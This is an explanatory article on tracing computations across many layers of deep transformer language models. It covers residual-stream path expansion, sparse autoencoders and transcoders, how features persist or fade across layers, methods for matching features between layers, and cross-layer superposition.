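# Tracing computation across many layers in deep transformers

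## Layers, the residual stream and what it means to trace a computation

Transformers are the neural networks behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and the largest openly available models have between about 60 and 130 of them. Tracing a computation means finding out which parts of which layers produced a given output, and how the result of one part fed into the next. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks. Deep models are hard to trace because every layer can pass its results directly to every later layer, so the number of routes from input to output grows exponentially with depth.

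### From text to prediction

A language model splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector, the token's *embedding*. In Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, each vector has 7,168 numbers, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). The layers then change these vectors step by step. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix, the *unembedding*, to get a score (a *logit*) for every token that could come next.

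Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions. For each token, each of several attention heads computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. At the word "it", for example, a head may bring over information from the noun that "it" refers to. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called *neurons*, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention mainly as routing and combining information, and MLPs as transforming features and retrieving facts.

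Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that layer $\ell$ receives, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Substituting backwards until only the embedding $h_0$ is left gives, for a model with $L$ layers,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\Big).$$

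Both formulas leave out normalisation, a rescaling step before each part. When researchers study a fixed input, they can fold most of this step into the neighbouring matrices.

This running sum is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Whatever layer 3 adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer adds the negative of it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Layer 3 can also affect layer 40 directly, without going through the 36 layers in between. Multiplying layer 3's output matrix by layer 40's input matrix gives what the paper calls *virtual weights*, which describe how much layer 40 picks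 up of what layer 3 wrote.

Because the unembedding is linear too, the logits are also a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum to measure how much each component contributed directly to the predicted token. This is a useful first look, but it covers only the last step. The MLP in layer 40 may have added a great deal to the right answer's logit, for example, but what it added depends on what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

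### Expanding the sum into paths

Following the computation further back means expanding the sum. Take a network of two blocks, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an input $y_0$. The output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big).$$

If $f_2$ is linear, the last term splits in two and the output has four terms: $y_0$, $f_1(y_0)$, $f_2(y_0)$ and $f_2(f_1(y_0))$. Each is a path from input to output. One skips both blocks, two pass through a single block, and one passes through both. A third block would double the number of paths, since every existing path could either enter or skip it. So $L$ blocks give $2^L$ paths. For 18 blocks that is 262,144, and for 126 it is about $8.5 \times 10^{37}$. These figures treat a whole layer as one block. Counting attention and MLP separately squares them, so an 18-layer model has about 69 billion paths.

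Elhage and colleagues carried out this expansion on small transformers that had attention but no MLPs. Attention is nonlinear because its weights over earlier tokens depend on the input, so they imagined running the model twice, first to record the attention patterns and then with those patterns frozen. With the patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens and the expansion is exact. In a two-layer model, it produces a direct path from embedding to unembedding, paths through one head, and paths through a head in each layer. The direct path can only capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A path through two heads behaves like an attention head itself, so they named it a *virtual attention head*. The number of ordinary heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of virtual heads grows with the square of the number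 of layers for those built from two heads and with the cube for those built from three.

MLPs are nonlinear, so for an MLP $f$, $f(a+b)$ is generally not $f(a)+f(b)$. A full transformer therefore has $2^L$ possible paths, but its output can't be calculated by computing a term for each path separately and adding them up.

### Most paths carry little

Nobody could inspect $10^{37}$ paths, but there is evidence that nearly all of them can be ignored. The oldest comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks that add each block's output to a running vector, much as transformers do. They trained one with 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks, and deleted blocks one at a time. This is an *ablation*, which means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see what changes. In a 15-layer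 network without the running sum, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance. In the 110-layer network, deleting a block usually made no noticeable difference, although it removes half of all paths. Deleting ten blocks leaves about one path in a thousand, and the error rate was still only around 0.2.

Veit and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient, the signal used in training, travels along paths of different lengths. It shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in a path. There are very many paths of medium length (the average is about 55 layers), but most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. These were image networks, and a path that carries little gradient in training may still matter for a particular answer. Still, the result makes it plausible that the computations that matter are shorter than the network's depth suggests.

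Elhage and colleagues devised a more direct test for transformers. They froze the attention patterns of their two-layer model and ran it repeatedly, each time substituting the head outputs saved from the previous run, so that only paths up to a chosen length could contribute. The improvement in the model's predictions from one run to the next is the contribution of the paths that the later run adds. Virtual attention heads added little, but the model was very small, and they expected that such paths might matter more in larger ones. The test also leaves out how one head can change where another attends, an effect that was important in the same model.

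Tracing a computation means finding the few paths that carry most of the effect. A single MLP does many unrelated things on different texts, so even a complete set of paths between whole blocks would not explain much, and researchers need a unit smaller than a block.

### Features, dictionaries and circuits

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so most work now looks for *features* instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually modelled as a direction in the space of activations, the intermediate vectors that the network computes. One feature might represent the colour blue: the activations point further along that direction when the text concerns something blue, and adding more of the direction makes the output more likely to concern blue things. Barez and colleagues require a feature to meet both conditions,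 so a direction that merely correlates with a concept does not qualify.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. A vector of 7,168 numbers could then hold far more than 7,168 features, provided that only a few are active at once. Many neurons have to share the residual stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so in the middle of a 50-layer model the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons.

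A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for pulling overlapping features apart. It is a small network that rewrites the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Given an activation vector $h$, an encoder computes a list of feature strengths $z$, a decoder $D$ turns the list back into a vector, and training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

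The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second pushes most of the strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For example, an SAE might rewrite the vector at the word "bank" as a strong "financial institution" feature plus a few dozen weaker ones.

An SAE describes what a vector contains but not how the model computed it. A *transcoder* has the same sparse form, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. One of its features might respond to the word "Digital" inside a title and add a vector to the stream that promotes words starting with D. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer version whose features can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers.

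Replacing MLPs with transcoders restores much of the linearity that MLPs break. If attention patterns and normalisation are also frozen for the prompt being studied, the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. The direct effect of one active feature on the input to another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight, so path expansion is possible again, with paths that run through features.

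A *circuit* is a part of this network of influences that accounts for some behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the invented acronym with "DAG". They found three main paths, which start from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word feed features for putting its first letter in the right position, and these feed a "say DAG" feature, which raises the logit of "DAG".

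In the unedited graph behind such a picture, around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can give millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections for a person to read, even though the model has only 18 layers.

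### How deep current models are

The 2026 entries below come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of model designs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large.

| Model | Released | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 (largest version) | April 2026 | 61 |
| Tencent Hy4 | August 2026 | 78 |
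| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | 78, of which 28 run twice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 80 |
| Mistral Large | 2024 | 88 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 93 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 108, counted by part |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 126 |

Language models have grown much less in depth than in size. GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020, more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

The counts are not all comparable. The 108 layers of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra are 12 attention layers, 48 Mamba-2 layers (a recurrent substitute for attention) and 48 mixture-of-experts layers, all counted separately. A mixture-of-experts layer is an MLP split into many "experts", only a few of which run for each token. Counted the same way, Llama 3.1 405B would have 252 layers. GLM-5.4 has 78 distinct layers, but it runs the middle 28 twice, so each token passes through 106.

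Some new models also depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes "hyper-connections" that strengthen the usual residual connections. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that these widen the residual path, while Kimi K3 connects layers through learned attention scores. Kimi K3's 93 layers form eight groups, and each attention part or MLP reads a weighted mixture of at most nine vectors: the embedding, the summaries of finished groups and the running sum within the current group. How much of an early layer's output reaches a late one therefore depends on the input, so an exact path expansion would have to freeze the mixture weights as well.

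The number of layers is only an upper limit on the number of steps that depend on one another. Suppose the MLPs in layers 10 and 11 both respond to the token's embedding and both raise the same logit. Neither depends on the other's output, so together they make up one step. The *induction head*, a circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer models, takes two steps. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. A head in the second layer attends to a position where that record matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. The second head cannot find the match until the first has written its record. If "Dursley" has appeared once, this circuit lets the model complete the name the next time it begins. A model with 126 layers might chain dozens of such steps or only a few.

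### What makes deep models hard to trace

Besides increasing the number of paths, depth can make the same feature appear at many layers. The residual stream keeps what layers add to it, so a feature that layer 5 writes may still be present at layer 60, perhaps in a somewhat different direction. A method that analyses each layer separately will then find the feature dozens of times and link the copies into a long chain that represents no new computation.

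Several layers can also build one feature together, each adding part of it to the residual stream. An SAE or transcoder trained on one layer's output will then find at best a fragment of the feature.

Finally, networks often contain redundant paths, so ablating one may barely change the output even if that path produced the answer in the intact network. The deletions by Veit and colleagues have this problem. If deleting a block does no harm, the block may have been doing nothing, or other blocks may have supplied the same result, and deleting that block alone cannot show which.

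## How features persist, change direction and fade across layers

A feature that layer 10 adds to the residual stream can still reach layer 90, but it often changes along the way. Later layers can strengthen it, copy it to a new direction, turn it into a more specific feature or cancel it. If they do none of these things, it slowly fades. Anyone tracing a computation therefore has to decide whether a feature at layer 90 is the one from layer 10 or a new one.

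### Persistence and fading

In the simplest case, passive persistence, a layer writes a feature and no later layer changes it. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked for such features in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, by comparing the SAEs of neighbouring layers on 10 million tokens. A feature for the word "panic" is present in the embedding, and each of the next five SAEs has a feature that responds to nearly the same tokens, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between each feature and its successor. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, likewise found strong continuity from layer to layer in the individual numbers that make up the residual stream.

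A feature can persist and still lose influence if the rest of the stream grows faster than it does. Before each attention block and each MLP, normalisation divides the stream by roughly its length, or *norm*, so a later layer responds to the feature's share of the stream rather than its absolute size. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured the norm in a range of language models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, it grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Most of the other models also had long stretches of exponential growth.

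Suppose a layer writes a feature as a vector of length $s$ when the stream has norm $N$. If the norm then grows by a factor $g$ at every layer and nothing touches the feature, its share after $n$ more layers is

$$\frac{s}{N g^{n}}.$$

If $s = 20$, $N = 100$ and $g = 1.05$, the feature starts with a 20% share of the norm. After 80 layers the norm has grown to about 4,960 while the feature still has length 20, so its share has fallen to 0.4%, about 2% of its initial value ($1/1.05^{80} \approx 0.02$). At this rate the share halves roughly every 14 layers.

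A late layer could compensate with large reading weights, but these would also magnify everything else that lies along the same direction. In a stream with 7,168 dimensions, a random vector typically has a component of about 1.2% of its length along any given direction. Real features are not random vectors, but the comparison suggests that a 0.4% share would be hard to pick out.

The estimate for eighty layers is an extrapolation. Over the 36 layers of GPT2-XL in which the residual stream's norm grows steadily, a feature would keep about a fifth of its initial share of that norm. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm falls over part of the network.

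Where the stream does grow, the growth comes at least partly from the weights. Each layer's input is normalised, so a growing stream does not by itself make the layer's output larger. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random normalised vectors into GPT2-XL's MLPs, the outputs still grew with depth, and between layers 30 and 43 they grew at the same rate as the MLPs' outputs in normal use. The attention weights also grow with depth, at about the same rate as the attention outputs. It remained partly unclear which MLP weights are responsible.

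### Amplification and erasure

To hold a 20% share in the example above, the feature's length would have to grow by 5% per layer, or one late layer would have to write it again at nearly 50 times its original length. Both are forms of *amplification*, in which a layer reads a feature and writes more of it in the same direction. In the comments on their post, one of the two authors guessed that models have a few amplification circuits for information needed much later, and that the rest decays. An SAE on the residual stream can't be used to distinguish an amplified feature from one that persists passively, so researchers have to look at what the attention parts and MLPs write.

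Deleting a feature is hard because a layer would have to write the feature's exact negative, but normalisation hides the feature's length. A feature of length 5 in a stream of norm 100 looks the same after normalisation as one of length 10 in a stream of norm 200, although deleting the first requires subtracting 5 and the second 10. Heimersheim and Turner therefore favour the explanation that stream norms grow because it is easier for a model to drown out old features with larger new ones than to remove them, though they call this a guess. The special token that opens a text is an exception. It cannot attend to anything before it, so its stream is the same for every text and the model can learn the right length to subtract. The falling norms in some EleutherAI models suggest that a model can sometimes predict the scale at other positions too.

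When measured with SAEs, however, features often seem to vanish between layers. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed on if its correlation with some feature in the next layer's SAE was at least 0.95. More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and in the later layers 80% did. A check found no sign of the missing features in the part of the stream that the next SAE fails to reconstruct. They suggest that the missing features split or merge with others. The threshold is also strict, so a feature that starts to respond to slightly different tokens counts as gone. Because truly deleting a feature is hard, many of these disappearances may reflect differences in how two SAEs divide up a similar stream.

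### Rotation and refinement

A feature can change direction as later layers add to it, even though no layer can rotate a vector already in the stream. Suppose layer 5 writes "panic" as a vector $v$, and layer 20 reads it and writes $w$, a vector of the same length at right angles to $v$. The stream now contains $v + w$, which is 45 degrees from $v$. If later layers keep adding to $w$ until it is three times as long as $v$, the cosine between the combined vector and $v$ drops to 0.32. Most of the feature then lies along $w$, although $v$ is still in the stream.

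Some of this drift affects the stream as a whole. The *logit lens* shows what a model would predict if it stopped early, by multiplying the stream at a middle layer by the unembedding. This assumes that directions mean the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end, which is not quite true. The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues (2023) therefore first applies a separate linear map for each layer, trained to bring the early prediction as close as possible to the final one. To measure the drift of individual features, researchers use crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries that give each feature a separate direction at each layer.

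Refinement changes what a feature responds to. In GPT-2 small, one feature at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related feature at layer 4 specialises in evidence in court. Refinement can also combine features. One layer-1 feature responds to places in the Baltic region, and another to place names, especially Estonia. A layer-2 feature for Estonia is almost never active unless both are, which resembles a logical AND. Balcells and colleagues found such cases with a measure they call *necessity*, the fraction of the later feature's activations in which the earlier feature was active too. It was at least 0.999 for both layer-1 features. A tracer has to treat these cases differently from persistence, because the later feature makes a distinction that the earlier ones did not.

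### What counts as the same feature

Researchers use three criteria to decide whether two features at different layers are the same. The first is whether they have the same direction, measured by the cosine between their decoder vectors, which are the vectors an SAE adds to its reconstruction when a feature is active. The second is whether they respond to the same inputs, which takes a large sample of text to check. The third is whether they have the same causal effect, so that removing or strengthening either one changes the model's output in the same way.

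When a feature rotates, comparing directions and comparing inputs lead to different conclusions about whether it is still the same feature. In the "panic" example, the features for $v$ and $w$ are active on the same tokens, but the cosine between $v$ and $w$ is zero. Their effects may also differ, because different layers may read $v$ and $w$.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares two ways of matching features between the MLP outputs of layers 12 and 13 in Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google. A language model judged whether the two features in each pair had similar meanings. It rated 17% to 20% of pairs as similar when features were matched by direction, and 59% when they were matched by the contexts in which they are active. The language model worked from descriptions of the tokens that activate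 each feature, which favours the second method, but the gap is large. An MLP's output also contains only what that layer adds to the residual stream, so these figures are weak evidence about features that persist in the stream.

Comparing features by direction can also mislead about their effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a 2026 audit of SAE features in a toy model, matches them to the known true features by absolute cosine similarity. A feature and its exact opposite therefore count as a perfect match, although strengthening one weakens the other. The first version of the audit's steering test didn't account for sign and always steered in the positive direction.

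A single feature can fail the causal criterion even when compared with itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature involved in copying may support the same operation in two texts while the copied value differs. Its effect on the logits then differs too. Comparing causal effects therefore requires choosing what should stay constant, such as the predicted token or the operation.

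### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided matching altogether by training one SAE on the residual stream of all layers. Each layer's vector at each token is a separate training example, so 1,000 tokens give 12,000 examples in a 12-layer model. After rescaling the vector $x$ to a standard size, the SAE computes

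$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b.$$

TopK keeps the largest values, 32 of them in the main experiments, and sets the others to zero. A feature has the same direction at every layer by construction, so the remaining question is where it is active. For feature $j$ at token $t$, the authors turned its strengths at the different layers into a probability distribution:

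$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} z_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. If it is equally strong at layers 4 and 8, the variance is 4.

Across 10 million tokens, individual features were active at many layers, but for any single token they were active over a much narrower range. The variance within a feature made up 54% to 88% of the total variance over layers. For a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the variance for the same feature across all tokens. A feature might be active at layer 3 for one token and at layer 9 for another, but it was seldom active at both for the same token. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

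A feature that seems to vanish after one layer may still be present. Only 32 features can be active at each layer, so a feature that fades relative to the rest of the stream can drop out of the 32 while its vector is still there. A feature that rotates will also stop matching the fixed direction learned for it. To test for rotation, Lawson and colleagues passed the activations through the tuned lens before training. Features were then active at somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern remained. The tuned lens aligns layers only as far as their predictions require, so it may leave other features misaligned.

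The SAE must also represent each layer well for its feature activations to be informative. Replacing the residual stream at a layer with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.35 to 0.76 in seven of the eight models, and by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B.

### Matching separate dictionaries

The alternative is to train an SAE for each layer and match their features afterwards. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treat this as a problem of putting two lists in the same order. If $d^A_j$ is the decoder vector of feature $j$ at layer $A$, their method, SAE Match, looks for the one-to-one assignment $\pi$ that minimises

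$$\sum_j \big\| d^A_j - d^B_{\pi(j)} \big\|^2.$$

A standard assignment algorithm solves this without running any text through the model. The full method also compares encoder weights, but comparing decoder vectors alone works about as well.

The growing norm causes a complication. SAE decoder vectors usually have similar lengths at every layer, and the larger scale of late layers shows up in the feature strengths instead. The SAEs in this study only count a feature as active when its strength exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_j$, and these thresholds grow with the stream. Balagansky and colleagues therefore "fold" each threshold into the weights:

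$$d'_j = \theta_j d_j, \qquad e'_j = e_j / \theta_j, \qquad b'_j = b_j / \theta_j, \qquad \theta'_j = 1,$$

where $e_j$ and $b_j$ are the feature's encoder vector and bias. The SAE's output stays the same, but the length of $d'_j$ now reflects the scale of its layer. In Gemma 2 2B this gave pairs whose descriptions a language model more often rated as having the same meaning.

Similarity declined gradually with the distance between layers and remained substantial for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning, even between adjacent layers. This may be because the SAEs for the first five layers differ widely in *L0*, the average number of features active per token, from 59 to 141. An SAE with 141 active features divides up the stream more finely than one with 59, so their features do not correspond. Choosing SAEs with similar L0 improved the match. A one-to-one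 assignment also forces a partner on every feature, even one that has just split in two or has no successor.

The matches were also tested by skipping a layer. Features from one layer were relabelled according to the match and decoded with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards this did little damage, but passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked as well or better. The result is therefore mostly evidence that a single layer changes the stream only slightly.

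### Feature flow graphs

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule and asked where each feature came from. They take a feature with decoder vector $f$ in the stream after a layer and look for its closest match in the stream before that layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. For each of these places $P$ the score is

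$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; f \cdot d^{(P)}_k,$$

where all vectors have length 1, so the score is a cosine. The combination of scores suggests an origin:

| Match in the stream before the layer | Match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Already present, then processed by this layer |
| Low | High | New at this layer |
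| Low | Low | Unclear |

The cutoff between high and low depends on the layer. Amplification would fall in the second row, since the layer writes more of a direction already in the residual stream. Repeating the matching step backwards through the layers links the matches into a *flow graph*.

In Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues checked which of the matched features were active together on web text, stories, mathematics and Python code. Up to about layer 5, many features had no active predecessor. The mix of feature origins was fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. After layer 18, fewer features came from the MLP alone and most came from the previous layer's residual stream. By this measure, the last third of the model mostly carries features forward, in sharp contrast to the 80% turnover in the later layers of GPT-2 small. However, the two studies used different models, and the GPT-2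 study's correlation threshold of 0.95 is much harder to meet than the Gemma study's requirement that a similar feature be active at the same token.

### How far the matches reach

Cao and colleagues compared both methods at several distances, using SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2. Their own method represents a feature by the contexts where it is most active, weighted by how strongly it activates in each. To compare features from two layers, it takes the target layer's activations for both sets of contexts and calculates how much one set would have to move to match the other. The table shows how often the language model judged a matched pair similar, for 100 sampled features at each distance.

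| Method | Layer 5 to 6 | Layer 5 to 11 | Layer 0 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Match, direct | 56% | 22% | 10% |
| SAE Match, chained | – | 7% | 6% |
| Feature flow, direct | 66% | 20% | 12% |
| Feature flow, chained | – | 8% | 5% |
| Cao and colleagues | 68% | 23% | 17% |

"Chained" means matching each layer to the next and following the links. Errors accumulate along the chain. If each step is right 66% of the time and the errors are independent, all six steps are right about 8% of the time, which is what feature flow achieved. Even at 99% per step, a chain across 80 layers would be right less than half the time. Direct matching avoids this problem but has to compare streams that have become less similar. Some of the scores may also be low because a feature from layer 0 has no counterpart at layer 11.

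The paper's second test replaced features with their matches and measured the model's loss. Between layers 5 and 11, the loss was 3.80 to 3.81 for every method in the table, although the methods' accuracy ranged from 7% to 23%. A low loss after replacement is therefore weak evidence that the matches are correct.

### Testing matches by intervention

A more direct test is to remove the earlier feature and see whether the later one turns off. Laptev and colleagues did this at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B. For up to 25 active features at each sampled token, they subtracted the matched predecessor from the activations where it occurred. Removing the closest match turned the later feature off much more often than removing a random one of the five closest. When a feature had predecessors in both the residual stream and a module, removing only one had less effect, which suggests that the other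 could partly compensate.

The test is close to circular for features that simply persist, because subtracting a vector from the stream will weaken a feature with nearly the same direction one layer later. The test confirms that the earlier feature feeds the later one, but the two could still have different effects on the output. The paper's steering experiments give more direct evidence about those effects. Suppressing matched features at several layers removed a scientific theme from generated text more effectively than suppressing only the initial set, as one would expect if the matched features share an effect.

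Balcells and colleagues ablated features in GPT-2 small across the full range of similarity scores. Pairs with higher correlations showed larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak. Redundant paths may explain some of the missing effects.

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained each layer's features to predict which features would be active at the next layer, and how strongly, starting from the last layer and working backwards. They then measured how much of a feature's connection strength to the next layer goes to its five strongest successors. With their method, this share was 55% in GPT-2 Large, compared with 23% for ordinary SAEs. Forcing all layers to share one encoder gave only 21%, the lowest of the eight methods they compared, so giving features the same index at every layer does not make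 them correspond.

With these dictionaries, a feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for content and one for attribution, some attribution features merged, and a feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor. The training objective rewards concentrated connections, which partly explains the 55%. The ablation results depend less on that objective. Removing the most active features changed the output more than removing others of similar strength. But these results are averages over many features, and the authors have not yet traced the causal effect of a single feature through every layer.

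*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies a stricter test to a simpler problem, matching features between SAEs that differ only in their random seed. It checks whether ablating matched features has the same effect on the output, and recommends reporting how many pairs pass alongside how many have high cosine similarity. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Researchers could apply the same test to features matched between layers.

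## When several layers compute one feature together

In *cross-layer superposition*, several layers compute parts of one feature, in effect in parallel, and no single layer holds the whole feature. This extends ordinary superposition, which spreads a feature over many neurons of one MLP, to neurons in different MLPs. Lawson and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for a small number of features that are active at several layers at once and encode one concept. Their definition does not require the layers to compute the feature jointly.

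### Neighbouring layers as parallel branches

Take the MLPs of layers 10 and 11, and ignore the attention between them. If the vector $h$ enters, layer 10 adds $f_{10}(h)$ and layer 11 adds $f_{11}\big(h + f_{10}(h)\big)$. The order of the two layers matters only because layer 11's input contains $f_{10}(h)$. For this reason Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe two layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection from the earlier to the later. Suppose layer 11 does not respond to what layer 10 wrote. It then adds just $f_{11}(h)$. If each MLP has the form $V\sigma(Wh)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, the two outputs add up to

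$$V_{10}\,\sigma(W_{10}h) + V_{11}\,\sigma(W_{11}h) = \begin{bmatrix} V_{10} & V_{11}\end{bmatrix}\,\sigma\!\left(\begin{bmatrix} W_{10}\\ W_{11}\end{bmatrix} h\right),$$

which is the output of a single MLP with twice as many neurons. A feature that uses neurons from both halves is in ordinary superposition in this wide MLP and in cross-layer superposition in the actual network.

Lindsey and colleagues think such splitting is natural when a model has more layers than the circuit it computes has steps. If a task takes ten dependent steps and the model has 80 layers, it has eight layers per step on average. A neuron can sit in any of them, as long as its inputs are ready and the layers that use its output come later. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, makes the same argument about training. Gradient descent often doesn't favor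 one layer over the next, so features can end up "smeared" across several. Its authors suspect that this starts in fairly small models, since it may not matter in GPT-2 whether a feature sits in the 17th MLP or the 18th. They believe that many features in large models are in cross-layer superposition, but did not measure how many.

### What a single-layer dictionary sees

Suppose that layer 10's MLP writes 0.6 of a feature, layer 11's MLP writes 0.4, and later layers respond only when the total exceeds 0.8. The total is 1.0, so they respond. A dictionary trained on either MLP's output captures only part of this computation, and that part can be misleading. Say that on some unrelated text layer 10 writes 0.5 and layer 11 writes −0.2, for a total of 0.3. A dictionary trained on layer 10's output would contain a feature that activates at similar strengths on both texts, 0.6 and 0.5, although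 later layers respond only to the first.

Ablation is also misleading. Removing layer 10 leaves a total of 0.4, and removing layer 11 leaves 0.6. Both totals are below the threshold, so each layer appears to have produced the whole feature.

An SAE on the residual stream after layer 11 avoids the problem, because the two parts have already been added together. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used residual-stream SAEs partly for this reason. But an SAE after layer 10 would find only 0.6, and later layers may add to some features wherever researchers place the SAE. A per-layer transcoder handles this worse, because it has to reproduce the output of one MLP.

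### Logic gates that belong to no single MLP

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq has proposed a toy network in which the splitting is unambiguous. It starts from a one-layer construction that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in their theory survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The inputs are yes/no features, only a few of which are active at once, and the task is to compute the AND of every pair. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, many more than there are neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are active. The result for a pair is the average output of all neurons connected to both inputs.

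Bushnaq randomly distributes these neurons among the MLPs of a deep network. The inputs and results occupy separate parts of the residual stream, so no MLP's output can change another's input. The deep network therefore computes the same gates as the single wide layer, but no single MLP computes a whole gate. Reading a gate's value before it appears in the stream would require combining neurons from all the MLPs.

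To an SAE halfway through the network, many wrong gates can look as strong as the right one. Suppose that each neuron connects to a tenth of the inputs, that each gate has four neurons, two of them in the first half of the network, and that only inputs A and B are active. All the neurons of the gate "A and B" fire. About 2,000 other gates contain either A or B, such as "A and C". A neuron of that gate fires only if it also happens to connect to B, which has a probability of 1 in 10. At the end of the network, a wrong gate looks fully active with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so there are 0.2 of them on average. Halfway through, only two neurons per gate have contributed, so the probability is 1 in 100 and about 20 wrong gates look exactly as strong as the right one.

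The damage depends on how many neurons compute each gate. With 100 neurons per gate, the right gate would already stand out at the halfway point, at half its final strength. But in a network that uses no more neurons than it needs, an SAE in the middle would mostly find partial results that don't mean anything yet.

*Circuits in Superposition*, by Bushnaq and Mendel, extends the idea from logic gates to whole small networks that share one large network. If the large network has more layers than the small ones, one neuron of a small network can correspond to neurons across a range of the large network's layers. The stream at any one layer may then contain "a lot of half-computed nonsense". Bushnaq and Mendel expect that real networks do not work exactly like this.

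### What the theory covers so far

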